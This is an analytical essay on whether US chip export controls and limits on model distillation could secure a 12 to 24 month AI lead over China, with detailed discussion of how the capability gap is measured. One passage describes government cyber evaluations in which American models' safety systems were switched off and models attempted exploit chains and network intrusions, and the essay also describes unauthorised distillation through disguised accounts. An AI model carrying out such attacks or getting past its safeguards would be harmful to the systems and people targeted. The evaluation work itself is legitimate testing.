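# Can limits on chips and model access secure a 12 to 24 month lead in AI?

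## What is the proposal, and where did the 12 to 24 month figure come from?

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a policy paper published by the American AI company Anthropic on 14 May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could move well ahead of China in artificial intelligence by 2028. If they act now, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" with their most capable models. To produce this lead, the paper proposes tightening limits on the advanced chips that Chinese developers can use and stopping those developers from training models on the outputs of American ones. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but in May 2026 Anthropic described the American lead only as "at least several months".

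Anthropic has a commercial stake in what it asks for. It sells access to its Claude models, and Chinese developers compete with it, often at lower prices. Action against copying would protect its main product. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, described this policy to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) and suggested that Congress consider restricting model access across the whole industry. Such a rule would impose on Anthropic's rivals a cost that Anthropic already bears. The paper's argument also matters to investors. The company filed for a public share offering on 1 June 2026, as the Washington Examiner reported in *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. The paper had appeared eighteen days earlier. In *Anthropic Files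 Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to computing power. That spending looks wiser if computing power gives a lasting lead.

Anthropic also has commercial reasons to oppose such limits. Chhabra described the ban on Chinese-owned customers as putting national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest", and the company's October prospectus lists further limits on China-linked customers as a risk to its market (summarised in Zhou's *The China Clause*, 2026). In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on one of Anthropic's most powerful models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic's conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. The company's interest in the conclusion does not make its argument wrong, but it does mean that its estimates need support from people who do not share that interest.

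### Basic terms

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The public frontier excludes models that developers hold back. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Meta and xAI also compete. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

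Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train, test and run models. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training text well, and a later stage rewards the model for solving problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Running the finished model, called inference, uses compute every time the model answers a question or carries out a task. A country short of chips therefore has difficulty both building a strong model and serving it to many users.

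More training compute tends to yield a better model in a fairly regular way, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, illustrated this with invented numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods reduce the cost of reaching a given result, so a technique that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. Amodei guessed that efficiency improved about fourfold a year, and said that companies use these gains to train smarter models rather than to reduce their budgets.

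A model's weights are its trained parameters. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. Customers can use a closed model only through servers that the developer or its partners control. Chinese developers have released many strong open-weight models, though Anthropic thinks they now keep more of their best work private.

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to certain countries or buyers. The American chip rules also apply to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. They cover the sale of a chip but not remote access, which means using a data centre's chips over a network from another country.

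Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones that behave much like them. Unauthorised distillation breaks the terms set by the stronger model's owner and often involves disguised accounts. American companies call it a "distillation attack".

### The argument

Anthropic starts from the claim that a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back. It says they have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but that these count for little without enough chips. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites a study which estimates that the United States would have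 about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. These figures are compatible because the first two compare the yearly output of two companies, while the third compares the total compute available to two countries.

Chinese models trail American ones by less than such a severe chip shortage would suggest, and Anthropic attributes this to gaps in the restrictions. It says smugglers bring banned chips into China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Chinese companies also rent access to chips they are not allowed to buy, and Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic also says Chinese developers distil American models without permission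 and use them as research assistants. It had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

On this account, closing the leaks would therefore widen the gap. The measures would also reinforce one another, because a developer needs some compute to use another model's outputs, so a tighter chip supply would hamper distillation as well. The argument depends most on the claim that the gap would widen. That claim requires that Chinese developers owe their present position largely to smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and comparatively little to their own methods, which no export rule can take away. Anthropic concedes that they innovate, but judges that their innovations have so far not made up for the missing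 compute.

In the last step, AI helps to build better AI. Researchers find more efficient methods by running experiments, which use compute, so the side with more chips should also discover more of these methods. As models do more of this research, the side with the best models gains a further advantage. Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to become an advantage in methods, and then "a durable lead in AI itself".

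### Two scenarios and three requests

Anthropic presents the choice as two scenarios for 2028. In the favourable one, Washington has tightened the controls and funded their enforcement. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". When an American company releases a much more advanced model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. The lead in this scenario is thus the time between an American release and the first Chinese model that matches it. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese companies have few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and the United States can press Beijing for agreements on AI safety from a position of strength.

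In the unfavourable scenario, the loopholes in the US controls stay open or Washington loosens the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Data centres from Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because their prices are low. China's military hackers get into critical infrastructure in most of the world.

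The two scenarios differ almost only in policy. Anthropic doesn't describe a future in which Washington tightens the controls and Chinese developers stay close anyway, or one in which Washington leaves the controls unchanged and the gap widens because American companies outspend everyone else. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, lists the restriction to two scenarios among the paper's unfounded assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. The missing scenarios are the useful ones for estimating how many months the controls themselves would add, because they separate the effect of the policy from everything else that changes the gap.

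The company makes three requests of American policymakers:

- Close the gaps in the chip controls. This covers smuggling, Chinese use of foreign data centres, and sales and servicing of the machines that make chips, with more money for enforcement.
- Restrict access to American models and deter unauthorised distillation, for instance through a law that makes clear the practice is illegal and through exchange of information among American developers and with the government.
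- Promote the export of American AI hardware and models.

The export drive aims to win market share and would do little by itself to lengthen a lead in capability. The claim of a 12 to 24 month lead depends on the chip controls and the limits on model access.

### The origin of the figure

Anthropic gives no calculation or source for the 12 to 24 month figure. The range appears once in the summary, qualified by "may be possible", and once in the favourable scenario, as a description of the world in 2028. The company does not say how much of the lead would come from limits on chips and how much from limits on distillation. The estimates that the paper does cite are ratios of compute rather than lengths of time.

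The goal of a large lead predates the 12 to 24 month figure. American officials used to apply what they called a sliding scale, under which they needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of a rival in sensitive technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave up that rule in a speech on 16 September 2022. JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* quotes him as saying that in technologies such as advanced chips, the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The chip controls followed on 7 October. They barred sales of chips above set thresholds for processing power and for the speed at which chips exchange data, as the analyst Gregory Allen explained in testimony to the House science committee. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says the controls were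 meant to wear down China's AI capabilities over time rather than stop them at once.

Anthropic's policy drew on that one for people as well as ideas. Chhabra worked at the National Security Council under Sullivan and presented the new strategy at Brookings (2022) two weeks after the speech. Speaking for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra asked the Senate for measures that would keep "as large of a lead as possible", repeating Sullivan's phrase word for word. Critics on the right have pointed to the connection. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) quotes a former Trump official who calls the company "a safe haven for Biden officials". But the policy has had support from both parties, and Amodei wrote about it with Matt Pottinger, who served in the first Trump administration. Their January 2025 op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, urged the incoming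 president to use export controls to establish "a historic advantage".

By then, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had also written about a lead measured in years. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that "a 2 year vs. a 2 month lead could easily make all the difference" once AI surpasses human beings. With a two-year lead, the leader could spend some months making its systems safe. Aschenbrenner was describing how much of a lead would be worth having. He doubted that chip controls could deliver it, because he expected that China could probably make enough chips of its own within a few years.

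Amodei's essay on DeepSeek came later in January 2025, after the Chinese company had released a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's. Amodei judged an earlier DeepSeek model to be close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and denied that this showed the controls had failed. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but hardly $100 billion, and that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips. He expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. The world would be "bipolar" if China could get the chips and "unipolar", at least for a while, if it could not, in which case a temporary lead might become durable. The 2026 paper's argument has the same structure, except that the date has moved to 2028, as Ding points out, and distillation, on which Amodei expressly took no position, is now half of the case.

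A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei added that the matter was urgent because China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and the decisive period for AI would very likely fall within those years. Chips are an input to AI models, and Amodei gave a much smaller lead for the models themselves. In May 2026, the month of the policy paper, Amodei said at a company event that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind Anthropic's, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

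None of these earlier statements contains the range of 12 to 24 months. The range is exactly double Amodei's estimate of the gap at the time, and it resembles the one or two years that Aschenbrenner thought would matter. It may have begun as a judgement about how long a lead ought to be, but the paper does not make clear whether it is that or a forecast.

### Three meanings of "lock in"

The phrase "lock in" can stand for three claims that differ widely in strength. The weakest is that the United States will reach such a lead once, meaning that at some point by 2028 an American developer will have a model that no Chinese developer matches for at least a year. One exceptional model could achieve this. How likely this is depends on how large the gap is now and how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from the chips and model outputs they would lose.

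Holding the lead is harder than reaching it. If an American company is 14 months ahead in early 2027 but no American company is more than six months ahead by the end of 2028, the United States will have gained a 12-month lead and lost it. To hold the lead, the controls have to survive shifts in political support in Washington and keep working as smugglers look for new routes and Chinese companies improve their own chips and methods. The most direct evidence of whether they can is how long earlier leads in AI lasted and how well the controls have been enforced.

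In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the lead even grows. This requires AI-assisted research to help the leader more than it helps a follower who can study what the leader has already shown to be possible. Amodei was more cautious in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, where he wrote that it was "unclear whether the unipolar world will last". Only a growing lead would be locked in, because it could survive some later leakage of chips or outputs. A lead that depends on enforcement is at risk as soon as enforcement weakens.

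## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is the gap measured?

On broad tests of capability in 2026, the best public Chinese models were usually four to eight months behind the best public American ones. Published estimates range more widely, from a gap that has "effectively closed" to most of a year. Much of this spread comes from the choice of tests, and some arises because "months behind" can mean two different things.

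### Two ways to count months

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. Analysts can look up the backward-looking gap from test scores and release dates, but measuring the forward-looking gap requires predicting how fast the follower will improve. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people who quote a gap usually mean the backward-looking one.

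Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 show how the backward-looking gap can differ from the time Chinese developers need to catch up. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores K3 at 157.3 and Fable 5 at 162.5 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best models have lately gained about 14 points a year. American companies had passed K3's level in early March, so the backward-looking gap was about four and a half months. Chinese developers still had to gain 5.2 points to reach Fable 5's level, which at 14 points a year would also take about four and a half months. If tighter controls halved their pace, they would need nine months, but K3's backward-looking gap would still be four and a half.

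The backward-looking gap is the distance in points divided by the leader's past speed, while the forward-looking gap divides it by the follower's future speed. Controls that slow the follower therefore lengthen the forward-looking gap first. The backward-looking gap grows only later, as months pass without a Chinese model catching up.

The 12 to 24 month lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario is a forward-looking gap, which runs from the release of an American model to the release of the first Chinese model that matches it. Nearly all the measurements below are backward-looking, so a 12-month lead in Anthropic's sense could begin on a day when the usual method still gave a gap of six months.

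### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests American and Chinese models. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months.

CAISI used a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If students answer different questions, their raw marks are hard to compare, so the theory estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats the models as students and the tasks as questions. Its formula for the probability that a model succeeds at a task is

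p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio between their odds, so a given difference in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the task is easy or hard.

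CAISI reports capability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 solves half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5's odds would be 14 to 1, or a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio between the two models' odds could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 18.

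To estimate the gap in months, CAISI looked for the closest American match to V4 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best models from each country, which were roughly eight months apart too.

The individual scores show where the gap comes from:

| Area | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
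|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
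| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

(These percentages differ by less than a factor of 14 in the odds would suggest, partly because each is an average over tasks of mixed difficulty, including some that both models find trivial.)

V4 is level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old at the time, in science and mathematics. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own benchmarks. V4 falls well behind on the first three tests in the table, none of which DeepSeek's report featured. These tests cover solving security puzzles, finding the rule behind an unfamiliar visual pattern, and translating whole programs from one programming language to another.

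CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is open to challenge. CAISI gave its five areas equal weight, although cyber and abstract reasoning each rest on a single test, so two tests on which V4 did badly account for 40% of the result, while three mathematics tests on which it did well account for 20%. CAISI ran only some of the cyber tasks and estimated the results for the rest. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so outsiders cannot check whether it is fair. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls and so has an interest in finding a gap that suggests they work.

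Some of these objections have good answers. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 did worst. Developers cannot train models on secret questions, whereas answers to public ones tend to leak into training data. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the best models, since all three in the table score above 90%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that each benchmark suits models of a particular era, so a single fixed set misleads anyone who compares models over several years.

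Epoch's index, which is compiled outside the government and draws on a partly different set of tests, gives the best support for CAISI's estimate. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it and GPT-5, an American model from August 2025, scores 150.0, so Epoch also places the two close together. But Epoch gives a higher score, 151.0, to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4. American companies had passed that level five months earlier. CAISI's eight-month estimate is sound for DeepSeek but probably too long for the best Chinese developer at the time.

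### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. It too uses item response theory, but works with a model's overall score on each benchmark rather than its result on each task. It also gives each benchmark a slope, a, so that a model with capability θ has an expected score of σ(a(θ − δ)). The difficulty δ is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope measures how sharply scores rise around that point. Benchmarks with steep slopes are better at separating models of similar capability, but they become too easy sooner than those with shallow slopes. Models don't all have to be tested on every benchmark, because the benchmarks they share place them on the same scale.

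Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150. These scores are imprecise. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and that five-point range equals more than four months of progress at the recent pace. Scores also change as Epoch adds results. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch's spring 2026 data and 161.7 in the September data.

Using this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. To measure each day's gap, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available and finds how long ago the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

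The same rule, applied to Epoch's later scores, gives a gap of between four and a half and eight months for January to August 2026. The gap can change abruptly. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the gap was seven months. Moonshot released K3 the next day, and the gap fell to less than four and a half months. China's underlying position did not change overnight, but an estimate made just after a strong Chinese release will show a shorter gap than one made just before it.

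Epoch AI has a lower figure for open-weight models, a group that includes nearly all leading Chinese models. It calculated in May 2026 that since January these models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile, because at 14 points a year an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so four months is best read as the low end of the range.

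### What 12 to 24 months would look like in points

At 14 points a year, a lead of 12 to 24 months equals 14 to 28 points. In July 2026 the gap between Fable 5 and K3 was about 5 points, so Anthropic's proposal would have to make the gap roughly three to five times as large.

*The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gave about 168 for that week, with 174 at the very edge of its 90% range. The best Chinese score in Epoch's September data was still K3's 157.3. That gap of almost 17 points is equivalent to 14 months at the usual pace, which would already put the American lead within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months.

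That comparison is unfair to China because it compares a model from July with one from November, and Chinese developers had released several new models in between. If the best Chinese score had also risen after July at a rate of 14 points a year, it would have been about 162 in November, 12 points behind the November model's 174. At that rate, Chinese developers would need another ten months to reach 174. But the gap would be only five to six and a half months if it were counted back to when American public models reached 162, which was between late April and early June.

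On these assumptions, the American lead in November was about six months looking backward and about ten looking forward. The two figures differ because the American frontier rose about twice as fast as usual between June and November. If that pace lasts, the backward-looking gap will remain modest for a while, even as Chinese developers have more catching up to do. If Fable 5.2 is a one-off, the forward-looking gap will shrink again, and the United States will have come close to a 12-month lead only in the weakest sense, through one exceptional model.

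### The case of Kimi K3

K3 is the clearest example of a model that looks level with the frontier on some tests and far behind on others. It is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

Some outside tests were nearly as favorable to K3. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ranked K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. K3 also ranked first in coding on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' work, according to RANE's *Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026). That ranking covers tasks such as building attractive web pages. scaling01 calculated from the Intelligence Index alone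 that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

The same analyst got a longer gap from the ECI. Epoch had not yet published a score for K3, so scaling01 estimated one of 155.5 from early results. That fell between two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March. The gap is 5.3 months counting from the weaker model and 4.4 counting from the stronger. Comparing the two countries' trend lines gives 6.1 months. Epoch's later score of 157.3 lies between the same two models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds. K3 did worse in mathematics, trailing the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

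K3 was weakest in cyber operations. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested it together for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their main test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets credit for each step from crashing V8 to taking control of it. K3 completed some of the early steps, and its overall score of 32% beat the 24% of GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. But it didn't reach the last step, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine, in any of the 41 cases. The best American models reached it in 20 on average.

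In a second test, each model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The gap therefore looks much larger when measured by how reliably models complete the attack than by whether any Chinese model can complete it at all.

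These cyber results are preliminary. K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, while other models' ratings use more tasks. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the American models' safety systems to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. The comparison still fairly shows what each country's developers can build, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

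Most of the disagreement about K3 comes from differences in which abilities the tests cover. Of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, 24 measured vision or agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task. scaling01 found none that covered cyber, biology, chemistry or serious mathematics. The Intelligence Index has a similar emphasis, with agentic tasks and short coding problems making up 58% of its weight by scaling01's count. Such an index may measure everyday usefulness well, but it misses some of the abilities that worry governments most.

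Another possible explanation is that Chinese developers train their models to do well on popular tests. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks K3's benchmark results overstate its ability. He also observes that its preliminary ECI score lay on the existing Chinese trend, which suggests steady progress rather than a leap. Training on the outputs of American models might produce uneven scores too. But at least some of K3's strength in agentic work is real, because it also did very well on a test that Moonshot could not have prepared for. *Kimi K3* (2026), also from Artificial Analysis, describes a private set of realistic office tasks, such as producing spreadsheets from thousands of files. K3 scored 1543, second only to Fable 5's 1574.

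K3 took almost an hour per task in that test and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A gap measured in months doesn't capture differences in speed and cost, which don't always favour American models. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks.

### Why a gap of 3% can be several months

Some well-known estimates express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7% ahead in Arena ratings as of March.

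A percentage lead of this kind means little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Arena calculates its ratings from users' votes, and only the difference between two ratings matters. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink every percentage lead without changing any prediction about which model users would prefer. At ratings of around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time, a small but real advantage. The gap also reflects only what users notice in ordinary requests, many of which are too easy to reveal which of two strong models is better.

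The ECI has the same problem. K3 scores just 3.2% below Fable 5, but American companies took more than three months to cover that distance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is two years older than Fable 5 and can do far less, scores only 20% below it.

### Models that the public cannot test

Public comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. RANE points out that the rankings in which K3 did well excluded Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been using a version since 24 February, according to scaling01's account of the company's documentation. Epoch had no score for the model, but scaling01 estimated about 161 on the ECI, with a range of 158 to 166, by converting figures that Anthropic had published.

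On 24 February the best public model was GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2. Anthropic therefore had a model about 5 points stronger than any public model, assuming the version its staff used was as good as the one it later announced. Public models took another two months to reach the same level.

Counting Mythos adds only nine days to the backward-looking gap, which otherwise starts on 5 March, when American companies publicly passed K3's level. It adds much more to the forward-looking gap, because the target is higher. Extending the Chinese trend line from July 2026, scaling01 projects that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its April announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. On the faster trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, this would happen in late December 2026, slightly less than nine months after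 the announcement. These projections assume that recent trends continue.

Published figures probably understate the American lead for this reason, but the size of the error depends on how much Chinese developers hold back too. If both sides delayed their releases equally, the gap between public models would be about the same as the real one. scaling01 thinks American companies delay more, because their more thorough safety testing might add a month and because they were unsure in mid-2026 whether the government would let them release their strongest models.

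### Estimates from October to December 2026

Estimates still differed in the autumn. According to China Daily, a Bloomberg Intelligence report put the gap at around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told the newspaper that the gap had narrowed from two or three years to two or three months. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, which has an interest in reports of rapid catching up, just as defenders of the controls have an interest in reports of a wide gap. But the article also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, on Chinese models' weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use, areas where CAISI and Epoch also found them furthest behind.

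All of these statements came before Fable 5.2. Later in November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap might reach nine months, though this figure was not a measurement. It is close to the ten months estimated from the index points for the forward-looking gap, and within the six to 12 months that Amodei claimed for Anthropic's models in May.

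In a post from 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) question the use of all such figures for policy. They want American companies to slow down so that safety research can keep up, and they ask what the gap would become if that happened. They divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. Assessing Anthropic's proposal requires the same division. A test score combines both parts, so even a perfect measurement of today's gap would not show how far Chinese models would fall behind if the American contribution stopped.

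## How would a compute advantage turn into months of lead?

A simple model can convert the compute ratios that Anthropic cites into a lead in months. At recent growth rates, an 11-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 18 months if progress comes from chips alone, but only about seven months if Chinese developers benefit equally from better methods.

### What compute pays for

A developer with more compute can train a larger model on more text. It can also do more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards the model for solving problems. Much of the remaining compute goes to experiments that compare possible methods, and to running copies of the finished model for customers and the developer's own staff.

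The final training run accounts for a small part of spending on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only 9.6% of that on the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% on final runs. Companies also pay for compute to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, on top of $4.1 billion on compute for research and training.

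The evidence for scaling laws is good. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the compute used to train frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, while the models improved. It is less clear whether Anthropic is right that compute produced most of the gains. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has risen 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before they answer. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

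Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability about tenfold a year. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. If the tenfold guess is right, better methods have contributed more than extra chips to growth in effective compute, but they have contributed less if the rate is the threefold that some earlier analyses assumed.

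### From a ratio to months

Suppose that the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, and that both sides' effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. After t years the follower's has grown by g^t. The follower reaches the leader's starting point when g^t = R, so the lag in years is

t = ln R / ln g.

For example, if the leader has 25 times as much effective compute as the follower and both sides grow theirs fivefold a year, the follower is two years behind, because it needs two years to grow 25-fold. The model assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that both sides have equally good methods, so R is the ratio of their hardware.

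The growth factor g is the growth in training compute multiplied by the improvement in methods. With Epoch's fivefold growth in training compute, the results depend heavily on how fast methods improve:

| Yearly improvement in methods | g | Lag if R = 7 | Lag if R = 11 | R needed for 12 months | R needed for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 14.5 months | 18 months | 5 | 25 |
| 2-fold | 10 | 10 months | 12.5 months | 10 | 100 |
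| 3-fold | 15 | 8.6 months | 10.6 months | 15 | 225 |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 50 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 50 | 2,500 |
| 50-fold | 250 | 4.2 months | 5.2 months | 250 | 62,500 |

Anthropic expects progress to accelerate. In this model, acceleration on both sides would make a given compute advantage worth fewer months, because the follower would close the same capability gap sooner. Each of those months might matter more, however.

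Some evidence supports the figures at the bottom of the table. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the minimum compute needed to reach a capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year once someone has reached it. This is the rate that matters most to a follower, and it would reduce the lag from an 11-fold advantage to between five and six and a half months.

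Growth in training compute could also slow, because training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew at that rate on both sides and methods improved tenfold a year, an 11-fold compute advantage would give a lead of about nine months rather than seven.

### The 11-fold estimate

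Anthropic credits the 11-fold figure, which assumes tighter American restrictions, only to "one study". Anthropic doesn't give a year or say whether the figure covers all chips in use or only newly made ones. This matters a lot because the American advantage is much greater in new chips than in the existing stock.

The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. The range reflects uncertainty about whether developers can use a faster, less precise form of arithmetic that only Nvidia's newer chips support. If the United States sold China unlimited numbers of the older H200 chip, the advantage would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

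Estimates of the existing stock are much lower:

- AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by a forecasting group, gave the United States about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15%, a ratio of 5.
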